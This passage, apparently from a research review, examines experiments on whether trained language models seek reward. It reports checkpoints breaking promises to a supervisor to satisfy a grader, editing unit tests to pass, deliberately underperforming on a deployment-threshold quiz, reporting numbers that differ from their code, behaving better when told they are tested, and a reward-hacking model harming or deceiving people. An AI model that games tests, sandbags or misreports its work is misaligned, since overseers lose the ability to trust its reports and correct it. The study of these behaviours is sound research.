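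The second authority helps show whose wishes a model is following. In early trials, the documents described the wishes of only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from these documents that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and began writing comprehensions. A model could likewise follow a grader because it assumes that users want the same thing. Giving the two parties conflicting wishes rules out that explanation.

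The most striking result concerned honesty, in a task that the model could finish only with a restricted tool. It could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
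|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers used log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), for most of their comparisons because a rate already near 0% or 100% can move only slightly closer to that limit. On that scale, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

When the late checkpoint believed that the grader wanted the task finished, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. The opposite belief changed its behavior much more, making it keep its promise. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both drew attention to honesty. Log Falsification also showed a small gap between the two sets of documents in the early checkpoint and a large one in the late checkpoint.

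In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest report that the task was impossible, concluded that the unit tests would fail, and broke the promise. A habit of breaking promises could produce the same action, but documents about a different grader wouldn't change such a habit so readily.

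### Controls and weak points

To check whether models simply follow whatever the latest documents emphasize, the researchers added ordinary users and a fictional European law as authorities and paired all four authorities with one another. They tested three harmless choices of coding style and trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the gap grew over the run in every pairing that included the grader and changed comparatively little in the others. The growth was uneven across tasks, and the gap between the grader and users probably shrank when the task contained an ethical dilemma.

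Two models from Redwood Research provided a separate check. Redwood had trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that edited tests. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that the training had changed this model less deeply.

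The documents did not mention editing tests. A narrow habit of opening the test file and changing it would not make a model more responsive to a grader's preferences about loops, so this training seems to have strengthened something broader than the exploit, though possibly still limited to programming.

The researchers also trained models to please a known authority, to see whether the method would identify it. On short Python tasks, the method identified the correct authority whether the model was trained to serve users, the grader or the leadership. On the three other sets of tasks, the model meant to serve users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attributed this to that model's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured graders. Even so, the method's failure on a case with a known answer makes its absolute numbers less trustworthy.

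*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* considers several other explanations for the rise in o3. Later checkpoints recalled the documents more often, which could explain the rise, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model recalled a preference correctly and got none wrong. The gap still grew in all three grader pairings. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on each of ten tasks, and those few may have been unusual. The rise also appeared among samples with similar amounts of reasoning, and in plain percentages as well as log-odds.

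A model that is better at programming might also associate coding style more strongly with graders than with company executives, without caring more about reward. Making the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide would test this explanation, but the researchers haven't done that yet. The honesty results make the explanation less likely because they don't involve style.

More analysis can't fix some limits of this evidence. The evidence of a rise comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks. Neither o3 study varied the diversity of training, so they don't test the prediction that diversity favours reward-seeking. Training on the documents might also have changed the model in unintended ways. The method took a lot of adjustment before it worked, so if another model shows no gap, that could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the training on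 the documents didn't work.

### The half of the test that is missing

The contrastive test uses similar logic to the devaluation experiments. The model learns a new fact outside the task, as the rats learned to dislike a food away from the lever, and receives no reward during the test that could teach it the new behaviour. If its behaviour still changes, the model must have connected the new fact with what it was doing.

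But the rat learned that the outcome was no longer worth having, whereas the model learns that a different action now brings the outcome. A high score stays as useful as before. This corresponds to the code example with the buggy scoring script but without the retirement notice. A schemer and a model that wants reward for its own sake would both switch to the newly rewarded action.

To separate them, researchers would also have to change what the model believes a good score leads to. They could train four copies of a checkpoint, teaching two that the grader rewards finishing the task and two that it rewards honesty. In each pair, one copy would also learn that the company uses scores to choose which version of the model to deploy, and the other that the company will delete this version whatever it scores. The researchers would then compare the grader gap under the two futures.

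| What drives the behaviour | Gap when scores affect deployment | Gap when deletion is certain |
|---|---|---|
| A wish for influence after deployment | Large | Small |
| Reward for its own sake | Large | Large |
| Habits that ignore the grader | None | None |

A model with a large gap in both columns would be like the miser who switches to gold. Its behaviour would adapt to whatever earned a good score, which a simple habit doesn't do, and it would do so whether or not the score served any other purpose.

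The second belief has to remove only the later benefits of a high score, while the grader keeps scoring and the scores keep updating the weights. If the documents said the company had switched its graders off, even a model that wanted reward for its own sake would stop trying to score well, because there would be no reward to get. The researchers would also have to guess what the later benefits are. A model that wanted its successors to share its values might still see a use for high scores after its own deletion, so telling it that it will be deleted isn't enough to show that its motive is terminal.

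A schemer that thought the deletion notice might be false would be harder to detect, because it would keep earning high scores just in case and look exactly like a terminal reward-seeker. One safeguard would be to build a model that seeks high scores only to get deployed, and check that the notice changes its behaviour. A schemer that is better than this model at spotting false beliefs could still go undetected.

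The quiz in the o3 study is a partial test of whether a model values its score for its own sake. Its instructions state that the developers won't deploy a model that scores above a certain threshold. The late checkpoint deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples and the released o3 in 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the released model was at least partly responding to the consequences for its deployment or abilities. A model that wanted a high quiz score for its own sake would have no reason to underperform deliberately.

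However, the model might have been trying to get a different score. In some late-checkpoint transcripts, it reasoned that the quiz was really testing whether it was clever enough to underperform. Failing would then be a way to please the grader it thought was behind the quiz. An experiment that changes the value of "a good score" has to establish which score the model is reasoning about.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes another partial test. Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks, and concluded that the resulting model was reasonably well described as seeking reward in the current episode for its own sake. The model would harm or deceive people when it thought that doing so would score well. It seemed aligned where grading wasn't salient, and it didn't cover for copies of itself when Anthropic used it to monitor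 for reward hacking. A schemer with plans beyond the episode would have had a reason to do so, which counts somewhat in favour of a terminal motive. The test isn't direct evidence about compression, because Anthropic created the trait by rewarding hacks, and nobody had shown that the model first wanted reward for some other purpose.

### Disputes over what the transcripts mean

One critic of the metagaming study objects that the concept depends on what a test's author had in mind. Suppose two people write the same coding exercise. One thinks the model should ignore the marking scheme, while the other expects the model to think about it. The same reasoning would count as metagaming for the first author but not for the second, even though the model sees only the text, which is identical in both cases.

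The critic's main example is a transcript in which the checkpoint was asked whether a quoted question was part of a process by which developers oversee the model. The checkpoint tried to remember which dataset the question came from and what its authors would have counted as correct. The critic considered this a reasonable response to an ambiguous question, and much like what a person would do. One of the researchers replied that they had included the transcript to show how tangled the reasoning could be, that they had never called metagaming harmful in itself, and that other examples were clearer. The researcher agreed that the definition needed work.

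The objection makes the metagaming percentages hard to interpret, since some of them may reflect badly posed questions. It applies less to the rise over training, because the questions stayed the same, and it hardly applies to the contrastive test, which measures actions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes some of its transcripts as cherry-picked, and its totals are less dramatic. In tests with graders described in the prompt, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted on a grader's wishes in 39% to 42%. Because the two checkpoints barely differ here, the evidence for a rise in reward-seeking comes from the contrastive test and the metagaming counts.

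Models may also mention graders only as an excuse. A model that has learned both to finish tasks by any means and to be a good assistant could reconcile the two by deciding that the developers must want the bad action. It would then mention the grader in its reasoning without being motivated by it. The promise experiment doesn't fully rule this out, because documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task give the model such an excuse. However, the gap also grew for writing a loop, which needs no excuse.

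The metagaming study's critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but doubts that this describes them in everyday use. In the critic's experience, recent models ask sensible questions about software design and write code without trying to cheat. Their remaining faults look like reflexes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for instance, can explain in detail why a user dislikes one of its verbal habits and then repeat the habit in the next sentence. If it were trying to please the user, or a judge who cared about the user, it should have dropped the habit once it could explain the problem.

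The critic proposes that models pursue the score flexibly when a situation looks like a graded exercise and otherwise rely on habits and ordinary helpfulness. Others report that models cheat regularly in their daily work, especially during long unsupervised runs. Such runs also look more like training, so both sides could be describing the same models accurately.

This would complicate the choice between a loss drive, which works across contexts, and a kludge. A motive that tracks the score carefully in coding exercises but has no effect in a conversation about software design is closer to a shard, though one aimed at the score. It would pass the contrastive test in the tasks Højmark and colleagues used and might fail it elsewhere.

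### Evidence from newer models

In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports signs in the network's activity that the model was thinking about a grader, even when it wrote nothing about one in its reasoning. These signs were most common in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit. When Anthropic suppressed this activity, the model did less of what its graders encouraged and received less reward, so the activity had some effect on behaviour.

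This makes it more plausible that the model in Log Falsification metagamed without saying so, although the evidence comes from a different company's model. But suppressing the signs mostly changed style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misbehaviour. The signs were also weaker in deployment than in training. A general drive toward reward should have had larger effects.

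By November 2026, at least one model's cheating appeared to depend on whether a prompt mentioned testing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Adding a line to the prompt that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%.

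The drop could easily be mistaken for evidence of better motives. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that considers hard-coding the answers to some unit tests, suspects that a grader would notice, and solves the problem properly. The model behaves as its developers intended, but it is seeking reward. By contrast, a program that drives a boat in circles to collect points exploits its reward without any concept of a grader.

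Fable 5.2 may have been like the careful model in Meinke's example, or it may have taken the added line as a hint about what the user wanted. That second possibility is the problem that led Højmark and colleagues to set two authorities against each other. Fable 5.1's steady rate looks more like a habit, but perhaps it interpreted the line correctly and still predicted that the benchmark would reward the shortcut.

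The post is based on a few days' work and presents its findings as very tentative. It also shows that the results depend heavily on what an evaluator counts as cheating. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 seemed almost perfectly honest until a closer look turned up solutions where the model had reported numbers slightly different from those in its code. The differences materially changed what the solutions appeared to do.

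### What the tests would look like for a predictor

vigji tried and failed to reproduce the o3 result in Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. This is the nearest comparison with a model that hasn't had such training. The attempt may have failed because the training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, or because the model hadn't adopted the beliefs. A checkpoint from before reinforcement learning may also have had other training after pretraining, such as practice at following instructions, so it can't stand in for a pure predictor.

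A commenter on *rl creates split personas* guesses that even base models have some awareness of graders, because people write exam answers to earn marks. But that would be the exam candidate's concern with marks, not the model's interest in its own loss.

The contrastive method could test for that interest directly by making the scoring script disagree with the text. One copy of a base model would learn from documents that files in a certain code collection use `i` inside the brackets, but that the scoring script counts `0` as correct. A second copy would learn the reverse. Researchers would then show both copies a loop from the collection and compare the probabilities they assign to `i` and `0`. A predictor with a loss drive would favor the character the script counts as correct, while one that only predicts text would favor the character used in the files.

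If the probabilities followed the script, a second pair of documents could describe a company that will delete the model however low its loss is. If the first copy gave `0` a probability of 0.70 when low loss affects deployment and 0.68 when deletion is certain, that would suggest it wants low loss for its own sake, or at least not as a means to deployment. A drop to 0.05 would suggest that it wanted low loss in order to be deployed.

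A positive result would need careful interpretation, because prediction training teaches associations as well as facts. A base model that had just read thousands of documents linking a scoring script with `0` might raise the probability of `0` through association alone. Højmark and colleagues limited this problem by balancing the amount of text about each authority, and a test on a predictor would need to balance documents about the script and the files in the same way. It would also need a comparison in which a program with no role in training counts `0` as correct. If the probabilities moved just as far for that program, the model would be following an association rather than its loss.
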